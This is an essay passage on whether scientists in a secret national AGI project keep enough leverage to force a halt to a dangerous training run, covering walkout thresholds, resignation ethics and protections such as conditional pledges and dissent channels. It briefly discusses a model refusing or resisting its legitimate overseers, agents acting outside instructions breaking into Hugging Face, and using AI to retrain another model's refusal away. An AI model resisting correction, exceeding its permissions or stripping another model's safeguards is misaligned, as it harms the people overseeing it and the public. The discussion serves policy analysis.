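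OpenAI announced that month that it had built an "automated research intern", again by its own measurements. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge the results and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI sorted its agents' activity by stage of research and found that they rarely did high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

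People also rescue tasks that go wrong. Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи* reports that, among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of those OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention.

OpenAI's newest figures, from November, vary widely by type of work. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents finished 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model) but succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs, which is close to the specialist's work in the earlier examples.

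She expected eight serious faults in the rest of her run. If an agent had a 79 percent chance of handling each one, independently of the others, it would handle all eight only about 15 percent of the time (0.79⁸). It would probably do worse, since most checks are routine and serious faults are often unfamiliar. But an agent that handled six of the eight would leave the project needing her for only two.

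### What an outside check found

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining data on Anthropic's released and unreleased models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

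METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement of it.

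Staff told METR that they used AI mainly as an assistant, which is the more important finding for the scientists' leverage. A project can move twice as fast and still depend on its people, as Anthropic evidently does at present. But METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

### Why partial automation can help the staff

Speeding up most of a process makes the remaining slow parts more important, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If a ten-hour job includes one hour of human work and AI does the rest instantly, the job still takes an hour, and nobody can shorten it further without the people who do that work.

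At Anthropic, human review of code became the constraint as Claude wrote more of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that a later company study found agents spent around 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input. Expertise also still matters a lot. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analysed about 400,000 coding sessions, reported that Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew the field better.

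The same changes may leave fewer people able to replace the experts. The share of junior staff among Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27 to 9 percent, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, and managers now look more for judgement and autonomy. Total technical hiring still rose because the company was growing so fast. But a project that stopped training juniors would eventually have nobody ready to replace a senior scientist who left.

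The scientists' leverage could last for years. The Decoder describes three futures that Anthropic has sketched. In one of them, people keep control of the direction while a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or more. Each of those 100 people might be very hard to replace.

However, there are signs that AI systems will develop research judgement too. Anthropic compared the next steps its models chose in research sessions with those people had chosen. gentic.news reports that the best model's choice was better 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. Safety researchers may also be replaceable, at least on problems with a clear score. In one Anthropic test, six experienced safety researchers proposed methods that closed an average of 20 percent of the gap to a perfect score, while Claude closed 85 percent. Neither test measured whether a model can decide which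 problem deserves a year's work.

### Ten people and the last tenth of the work

Suppose 100 researchers have 40 weeks of work left, and any of them can cover for any other. Ten threaten to leave unless the president halts the run for six weeks. If they go, the other 90 need 44.4 weeks to finish, a delay of 4.4 weeks. If exposure is again as bad as a 10-week delay, a walkout is as bad as a 14.4-week delay, so the president should yield if the chance of a walkout is above 42 percent (6 ÷ 14.4).

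Now suppose AI does 90 percent of the tasks. The people who used to do them have gone to other jobs, and the same ten scientists do the rest, including choosing experiments and dealing with faults the AI can't fix. If they leave, the work stops for 20 weeks while the project finds and trains successors. The threshold falls to 20 percent (6 ÷ 30) because nobody can cover for the scientists now, though they are no more skilled or determined than before. Kremer's O-ring model gives the same result, since one badly done task reduces output more when the others are done well.

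Full automation eliminates the delay. The president then fears only exposure, so the threshold rises to 60 percent (6 ÷ 10). If the walkout stays secret, he loses nothing by refusing.

The ten scientists can lose their leverage before AI is as good as they are. Suppose AI could do their tasks, but so badly that the run would finish five weeks late. The president would prefer that delay to a six-week halt, unless he also feared exposure.

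| Who does the work | Delay if the ten leave | President yields above, if the walkout is public | President yields above, if it stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people | 4.4 weeks | 42% | Never |
| AI does 90 percent, ten people do the rest | 20 weeks | 20% | 30% |
| AI could do the rest badly | 5 weeks | 40% | Never |
| AI does everything well | None | 60% | Never |

In the secret project, the ten have leverage only in the second row. Even then, they are few enough for the president to buy off. Retention bonuses of the size Turner imagined at Google would cost him $150 million in total, a small sum for a national project.

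### Why they might miss the turning point

The president could have a replacement for the ten scientists ready without using it. His managers might have an AI system decide the same questions as the scientists for a month and then compare the results. If the managers kept the comparison secret, the scientists would notice no change in their work or in how their advice was received. Compartmentation would make the secret easy to keep, particularly if the scientists could use only an older model.

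The scientists' own experience could also mislead them. An engineer who writes complex inference code sees agents fail at it most of the time and may conclude that the project will need people for years, even though agents are learning to do her colleague's job.

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that its best internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), partly because a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers about the value AI added to their work, its own staff gave the lowest estimates, which METR suspected was because they remembered earlier studies in which people had misjudged their gains. A scientist who overestimates how much AI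 helps her may conclude that she is already dispensable and give up a threat that would have worked.

Full automation is also the wrong milestone to watch for, although it is an easy one. In a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company for overlooking how much AI could accelerate research before automating it completely. The scientists could make a similar mistake, since the stage in the third row of the table comes before full automation.

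Even scientists who understood all this would find it hard to decide when to act. Suppose a threat has a 40 percent chance of success today and a 60 percent chance in three months if AI still cannot replace them by then. If there is a one-in-three chance that it can, waiting also gives them a 40 percent chance (two-thirds of 60). If the risk is any higher, they should act now. But the president may not have overridden the safety board yet, and until that happens they can only make a conditional threat, as Bacher did.

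### Could the AI systems refuse instead?

Anthropic has tried to give Claude a version of the check that would be lost if AI replaced people. In January 2026 it published a constitution, a document that sets out the values and behaviour it wants Claude to have and that it uses in training. The constitution says that people who seized power illegitimately have historically needed "many human hands", including soldiers, officials and employees. Anthropic worries that replacing these people with AI would remove a check, so it wants Claude to refuse to help with such seizures of power, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. It wants Claude to refuse even if the request comes from Anthropic.

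Claude is supposed to judge whether power is legitimate by considering whether someone is gaining it through a fair process, remains accountable to courts, elections and other checks, and acts openly. A president who secretly broke the law that gave the safety board its veto would do badly on all three. But Claude would also have to recognise his order as a bid for power. If the president sincerely feared a rival state, he might only be reckless, and Claude would have to object to the danger instead. Claude's constitution does let it decline tasks it finds sufficiently unethical, as a conscientious objector.

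Claude might also know too little to object. Like the engineer in her compartment, an agent asked to restart a crashed job sees only its own task, but it also cannot notice a frightened colleague in the canteen. The project could tell it that the board had approved the run.

If Claude recognised the danger, its refusal would be easier to believe than a scientist's threat to resign, because an AI system has no salary to lose and the project could test thousands of times beforehand whether it refuses.

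### Retraining the model

But a government could train the refusal out of the model, or order a version that never had it. Anthropic's constitution covers its mainline, general-access models, and the company acknowledges that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. Google has already agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request. A state project could also train its own model without the refusal.

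Training the model to refuse unlawful commands could preserve the staff's leverage for a while, because the project would have to retrain the model before it obeyed them. An engineer may restart a crashed job without thinking about it, but an order to make the model obey unlawful commands is hard to misunderstand. That order would give the staff a clear occasion to refuse, and they would still have some leverage if the project needed them to do the retraining.

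This reply weakens as AI learns to do the retraining. Anthropic has tested whether Claude Sonnet 5 could fix alignment failures, meaning departures from the behaviour developers intended, in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. An AI could use much the same skills to remove another model's refusal. The president might then need only one obedient model and someone to instruct it.

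### The danger of a model that refuses

The other objection is that a model that refuses its legitimate overseers is itself dangerous. It might wrongly conclude that a lawful safety board had fallen under the president's control, and ignore the board's order to stop. A scientist who makes such a mistake affects her own work, but copies of one model could all make it at the same time. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at once on its most-used internal platform.

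Developers cannot yet be confident that a model's judgement is sound. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). That summer, agents acting outside their instructions had broken into Hugging Face.

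Anthropic's answer is to separate refusing from resisting. Claude may decline a task and explain why, but its constitution tells it not to deceive its overseers, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere or resist being shut down or retrained. For now, Anthropic also wants it to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing. If Claude refuses when it shouldn't, people can stop and correct it, so the mistake mostly causes delay.

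But the same limits protect a president who is in the wrong. If the model never resists retraining or contacts outsiders, it cannot stop him from retraining it or expose him. Its refusal delays him only until the project produces an obedient version. If that takes three weeks, he will prefer it to the safety board's six-week halt. If it takes ten weeks because retraining damages the model and the project has to repair it, he will lose less time by granting the halt.

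## Should scientists have this power, and can it be strengthened in advance?

Like generals, the scientists who might make a president halt a training run are not elected and cannot be voted out if they are wrong. American scholars of the military have argued for years about whether a general who thinks a lawful order is disastrous may resign in protest, and much of their argument also applies to an AGI project.

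### The case against generals who resign

In 2014 commentators urged General Martin Dempsey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to resign over President Obama's strategy against the Islamic State. The political scientist Peter Feaver replied in two essays that a threat to resign coerces civilians into adopting the policy the military prefers. He argued that presidents would respond by promoting pliant officers over capable ones. Generals also make mistakes and disagree among themselves, he added, and Congress and the voters are the ones who should punish a president's bad decisions. In *Resign in Protest?* (2017), Feaver still thought it very unlikely that a crisis of this kind would leave the country better off. The historian Richard Kohn adds in *On Resignation* that a general who resigned would probably fail to change the policy anyway.

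These objections also apply to scientists. A president who had lost one dispute with his staff would recruit the next group for obedience. Researchers disagree widely about how dangerous advanced AI is, and their expertise may be less reliable than it looks. Golby (2015), in *Beyond the Resignation Debate*, points out that officers rarely, if ever, experience war twice at the same level of responsibility, so their judgements about it are unusually uncertain. Scientists have even less experience to draw on, because nobody has built AGI. If they overestimate the danger, their refusal might give a rival state the lead for no benefit.

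Feaver asks anyone who favours protest resignations whether they would welcome one against a policy they had recommended. Readers who hope that scientists would refuse a reckless training run can similarly ask whether they would welcome the project's best engineers threatening to resign unless the president abandoned a treaty he had signed with China to slow AI development.

### Where scientists differ from generals

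Feaver is defending voters against people who command troops. An engineer who quits commands no one, and the president can find someone else to do her work. This difference could shrink as the project succeeds. The few people who know how to run a very powerful AI system might control something as dangerous as an army, and if they used it to dictate foreign policy, they would deserve Feaver's criticism. A scientist who declines to do her own part of a dangerous task is easier to defend than a group that sets conditions for returning to work.

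Many people who resign aren't trying to coerce anyone. Clark (2021), in *Should We Stay or Should We Go*, found that more than 100 federal officials resigned on principle during Trump's first term. In their letters and articles, they wrote that they wanted to avoid taking part in something or distance themselves from it, or that they thought staying was futile. Clark thinks such resignations are most powerful when several senior officials threaten them together, but Feaver also has most reason to object to these joint threats.

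Feaver does agree that officers must resist an illegal order, if necessary by resigning in public. If Congress has given the safety board power to forbid a run, an order to continue a forbidden run is illegal, and even Feaver's principle supports a scientist who refuses it. But he adds that an officer may not decide alone what is legal and must accept the ruling of the competent civilian authorities. A president could easily get his own lawyers to approve the override, as George W. Bush did in 2004. Feaver's example of a binding ruling, the Supreme Court's approval of the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War, carries much more authority than such approval. Until a court has ruled on the override, the statute and the board's vote seem a better guide to the law than a memo from the White House.

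If the board's role is only advisory, the override may be unwise but lawful, and the scientists have a weaker case for refusing. Feaver would still let officers advise the president privately, answer Congress honestly when it asks for their opinion, and correct the record if the president misstates their advice. These options may not be enough in a secret project, where a scientist may have no way to reach the president and most of Congress may not know the project exists. Voters also cannot punish a mistake they do not know about. The case for refusing therefore becomes stronger as the president closes off other ways to object.

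Some military writers would give officers more freedom to disobey or resign. Andrew Milburn, a Marine lieutenant colonel, argued in 2010 that officers must disobey immoral orders even if they are legal, according to World Politics Review's *Over the Horizon*. James Dubik, a retired general, would let a senior officer resign over a strategy that wastes soldiers' lives, as long as he does so privately. Golby replies that almost any general who loses an argument could claim that lives are being wasted. A rule that let AI scientists refuse work they consider "too dangerous" would be just as easy to stretch. The board's vote is a better trigger for refusal because it is a definite event and its members' job is to judge the danger.

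Golby also doubts that a general could resign quietly during a war, because his staff would leak the reason and Congress would ask questions. But a scientist can all too easily leave a secret project quietly.

Feaver's fear that protest resignations will become common has not come true in the armed forces. The share of veterans who thought a senior officer should resign in protest over an unwise order rose from 27 percent in 1999 to 59 percent in 2014, according to Golby. Yet The Strategy Bridge's *Exit as Voice* (2020) found that no serving general or admiral had resigned on principle in the previous 20 years.

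### An argument for noisier resignations

After Vietnam and Watergate, Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck argued in *Resignation in Protest* (1975) that more officials should resign in public. They thought public resignations would check the president from inside the executive branch and improve public debate even when they failed to change a policy.

Shapiro (1976), in *Book Review*, reports figures on twentieth-century resignations which show that speaking out harmed American officials' careers. Only 8.7 percent of American officials who resigned did so in protest, and only 3 percent of those protesters regained a post as senior as the one they had left, compared with 20 percent of those who left quietly. In Britain, more than half of those who resigned went public, and 45 percent of them returned to an equal or higher post, compared with 42 percent of those who left quietly.

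Shapiro objects that these figures do not show why anyone failed to return. A protester might have lost his chance because a different party took office, or might no longer have wanted a government job. The comparison with Britain is still useful, because a British minister who resigns normally keeps his seat in Parliament, and with it a salary and a place to explain himself. For that reason, Weisband and Franck proposed a constitutional amendment that would fill the American cabinet with sitting members of Congress. An AI scientist can't have a seat in Congress, but after resigning she could still have an income and an audience she can lawfully speak to.

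Shapiro also opposes any internal check. He argues that the Constitution gives the president the power to act quickly, and that officials who could bargain by threatening to resign would weaken the president most in a crisis. This is a serious objection to a general right to obstruct, but it has less force against a refusal tied to the board's vote, because Congress would already have decided that this kind of decision should not be made quickly.

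Benjamin Davis, a law professor, drew a gloomier lesson from the book. In *Muslim Ban or Otherwise* (2017), he advised officials to object internally and risk dismissal instead of resigning in protest. A scientist following this advice would refuse the task and make her managers decide whether to dismiss her.

The scientists' power is therefore safest when it is limited to refusing to work on a run that a lawful body has forbidden. The protections below would make such refusals easier, and most need to be in place before the project starts.

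### Terms to settle before taking the job

A scientist has a strong bargaining position before she accepts a post, because the project needs her and nothing she writes is secret yet. She could state in her acceptance letter what would make her resign, as Robert Bacher did at Los Alamos.

The conditions for resigning have to be precise. Clark recounts the advice that commentators gave people considering jobs in Trump's first administration. Benjamin Wittes suggested that candidates for some posts obtain a promise that their department would not have to do "anything horrible". Eliot Cohen told them to keep a signed, undated resignation letter in their desks, though five days later he advised them not to join at all. An undated letter doesn't commit its writer to resign, and officials can argue for months about what is horrible. A better letter would take effect seven days after the project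 continues a run that the board has voted to stop.

The president would then know in advance that overriding the board would lead her to resign. He could get around this by hiding the vote from her or abolishing the board. She could therefore also commit to resign unless the project's director confirms in writing each month that the board still exists and that nobody has overridden it. The director could still lie, but he would have to do so in a signed statement.

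A contractual right to decline tasks would let a scientist refuse without resigning. The Energy Department's safety rules have long let contractors' workers decline a task if they reasonably believe it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury to them and there is no time to report it through normal procedures. An AGI project could write a simpler clause letting staff decline to work on any run the board has forbidden. Managers could reassign them but not dismiss them or cut their pay. Scientists would not have to prove that the model was dangerous, and the clause would keep worried people on the project, where they could notice later problems.

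A president could undermine the clause by dividing the work so finely that nobody knows which run they are helping, so the project would have to tell staff when a task belongs to a forbidden run. He could also break the contract, and a court might award the scientist damages a year later, after the run had finished. The clause is therefore most useful to a scientist whose managers cannot do the task without her.

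Pay can also be used to pressure scientists to stay silent after they resign. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, although the shares made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the threat after journalists reported it. A state project could avoid this pressure by letting departing staff keep whatever they have earned, with no promise of silence beyond the secrecy rules.

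The project could also offer severance pay to people who resign over an override. Executives often have contracts that pay them if they leave for a "good reason", such as losing their main duties. In the earlier game of exit and voice, severance that raised the value of leaving from −0.2 to 0.5 would make a scientist's threat to leave believable. Raising it to 0.8 might tempt her to leave without objecting, but the project can prevent this by paying only those who object first and get no answer within, say, a week.

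The president could block the payments or dispute every claim. An independent trustee could hold the money from the start, though Congress would have to authorise this for federal employees.

### A pledge that waits for enough signatures

One scientist's promise to refuse may not be enough to stop a run, and few people want to be the only one who refuses. A conditional pledge addresses both problems by binding nobody until enough people have signed it.

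Suppose a project has 40 key scientists, and each may sign a promise to refuse to work on a forbidden run if enough others refuse too. Each scientist who signs tells a trusted lawyer the smallest group she would join, counting herself. Ten scientists say 10, fifteen say 20 and five say 35. The other ten don't sign.

Without the pledge, nobody refuses, because nobody is willing to go first. With it, the lawyer starts with all 30 signatories and removes anyone who asked for a group larger than the one that remains. The five who asked for 35 drop out. The other 25 each asked for 20 or fewer, so the pledge binds them all. This procedure finds the largest group whose members are all willing to act together, whereas crowds in Granovetter's model grow one person at a time.

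The organiser could easily have chosen badly if she had set one threshold for everybody. A pledge that took effect at 30 signatures would have bound nobody, because only 25 people were willing to act in a group of that size. A pledge that took effect at 10 would have attracted only the ten boldest, because the others would have risked having to act in a smaller group than they would accept.

The president can attack the pledge by offering bonuses to people who withdraw. If six of the scientists who asked for 20 withdraw, only 19 of the 25 are left. The other nine who asked for 20 then drop out too, and the pledge binds only ten. If one of the six is instead from the ten boldest, the pledge collapses, because the nine left in that group all wanted at least 10 people. The lawyer should therefore keep the names and numbers secret, so the president doesn't know whom to approach.

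People may also break their word. The Free State Project asked libertarians to promise to move to New Hampshire within five years once 20,000 had signed. It reached that number in February 2016, but by 2022 only about 6,000 people had moved. Refusing is less demanding than moving house, and colleagues would notice who kept working. Even so, a president might reasonably expect fewer than 25 scientists to refuse.

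Federal employees are banned from striking, so they would be safer promising only to use whatever legal right they have to decline unlawful tasks. Researchers still at private companies have more freedom to organise, and they can do it before secrecy rules prevent them from discussing it with one another.

### A ruling on the objection

Hastings-Woodhouse distinguishes dissent channels that only report a disagreement to the leadership, which need do little about it, from channels that must reach a resolution. She wants the second kind, and her best model is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process for differing professional opinions. A panel of three reviews each case, ideally people with the right expertise from outside the objector's chain of command. In an AGI project, members of the internal audit team could serve on the panel. A surrogate could argue the case so that the scientist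 stays anonymous, and the scientist could appeal an unfavorable ruling.

Such a channel would help most before the board votes. An engineer whose manager has ignored a worrying test result could get a ruling from people who do not work for that manager. The channel might also expose a board that the president had filled with people who approve everything. It would achieve less after the president had openly overridden the board, because the president would already know that experts thought the run unsafe.

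He could weaken it by delaying cases, appointing friendly panellists or treating their rulings as advice. The rules should therefore give the panel a few days to rule and require the project to pause the disputed work until it does. The government can act quickly on urgent warnings when it plans for them. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a system that American agencies set up in 1959 for critical intelligence. In its first year, the system cut the time such reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

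Legal protection against retaliation also needs strengthening. The Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistleblowers, says it is "untested" whether existing law covers people who use dissent channels. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests amending the law to cover them. She also points to a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. This would suit AI better than the current requirement that the danger be specific.

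Since few lawyers have clearances, Congress could also pay for a small independent office of lawyers who already hold them. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court offers a partial precedent, since it has kept a list of outside experts since 2015 who are eligible for clearances and can argue before it. The office's lawyers could tell a scientist within a day whether an order was lawful and what she could say to Congress. They could also hold the signatures for a conditional pledge.

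The president could withdraw the lawyers' clearances, as he did with Mark Zaid's, or deny them access to the project's compartment. Congress could forbid this, but the lawyers might have to sue to regain access while their client waited.

### Protection after a refusal

The scientist's clearance needs similar protection. Congress could bar anyone from suspending it without an independent panel's consent for six months after she refuses a forbidden task or uses the dissent channel, and could let her sue if someone does. The Supreme Court left room for such a law in *Egan* when it noted that courts usually defer to the executive "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise".

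A spy could abuse this protection by filing a complaint to keep her access, so the panel would need the power to suspend someone the same day on real evidence. A determined president could leave the scientist's clearance alone but remove her from the project's access list, so the law would have to cover access too. He could also claim that the Constitution gives him control over secrets whatever Congress says, and fight her in court until the run was finished.

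If a scientist leaves, somebody outside the project should find out why. Companies listed on American stock exchanges already have to follow a similar rule. When a director resigns over a disagreement about how the company operates, the company must disclose it within four business days and publish any letter the director wrote about it. An AGI project could be required to report departures to the leaders of both parties on a congressional committee whose members and staff can read the project's secret details.

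This would turn many silent resignations into warnings. If five people each left a different compartment over the same danger, they might not know about each other, but the committee would see all five reports. In the earlier example of a secret walkout, the president should grant the halt if the chance of a walkout is above 30 percent. If he thinks the committee's questions would be as bad as another five weeks of delay, the threshold falls to 24 percent (6 ÷ 25).

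The project might describe the departures as personal, as Joseph Rotblat had to describe his. It would be safer to report every departure of technical staff, with a statement that the scientist writes and managers cannot edit. The president could still claim the reports are privileged, or a committee led by his own party could ignore them. Sending them to both parties at least ensures that someone with a reason to ask questions has read them.

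### Recruiting people who ask for nothing

A president could avoid many of these protections by hiring scientists who don't ask for them, if there are enough of them. Suppose the project needs 30 people, and 45 people in the country have the necessary skills and can get a clearance. If 15 of them insist on protections, he can hire the other 30. If 16 insist, he is one person short and has to negotiate or lower his standards.

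Congress could solve part of the problem by writing the protections into the law that funds the project, so that all staff have them whether or not they asked. This would be better than individual contracts, which favour famous researchers and do little for a junior engineer who notices something wrong. The protections would make refusing less risky, but the president could still choose people who would never want to refuse.

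A president who took over an existing company would have less choice of staff, because he would need the people already working there. Researchers at the leading laboratories could ask their employers now for terms that would still apply if the government took control. Employers may resist, since staff could use the same terms against them. But a company that wants to keep scarce researchers has a reason to agree, and negotiating would be much harder after a president had ordered the company to work faster.

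### When the staff oppose the board

Any protection that helps scientists defend a safety board could also help them defeat one, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. The drafters can reduce this risk by tying the protections to the board's decisions. Severance would go only to people who left after the board was overridden, the right to decline tasks would cover only runs the board had forbidden, and the conditional pledge would apply only when the board had voted no. Engineers who thought the board was too cautious could still resign, but without these protections.

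Some protections cannot be so selective. An engineer who thinks a halt is mistaken has to be able to use the dissent channel, because he may be right, and a lawyer must advise him as honestly as she would anyone else. But only the board should be able to restart the run, after looking at the evidence.

The board is also less vulnerable to a walkout than the president is. If the engineers leave because a run has stopped, the run stays stopped, as the board ordered. The delay hurts the president, so the engineers would direct their threat at him. Fixed terms would protect board members from dismissal during the dispute, but would not stop the president from giving in to the engineers. If he did, only colleagues who disagreed with the engineers would be left to refuse.
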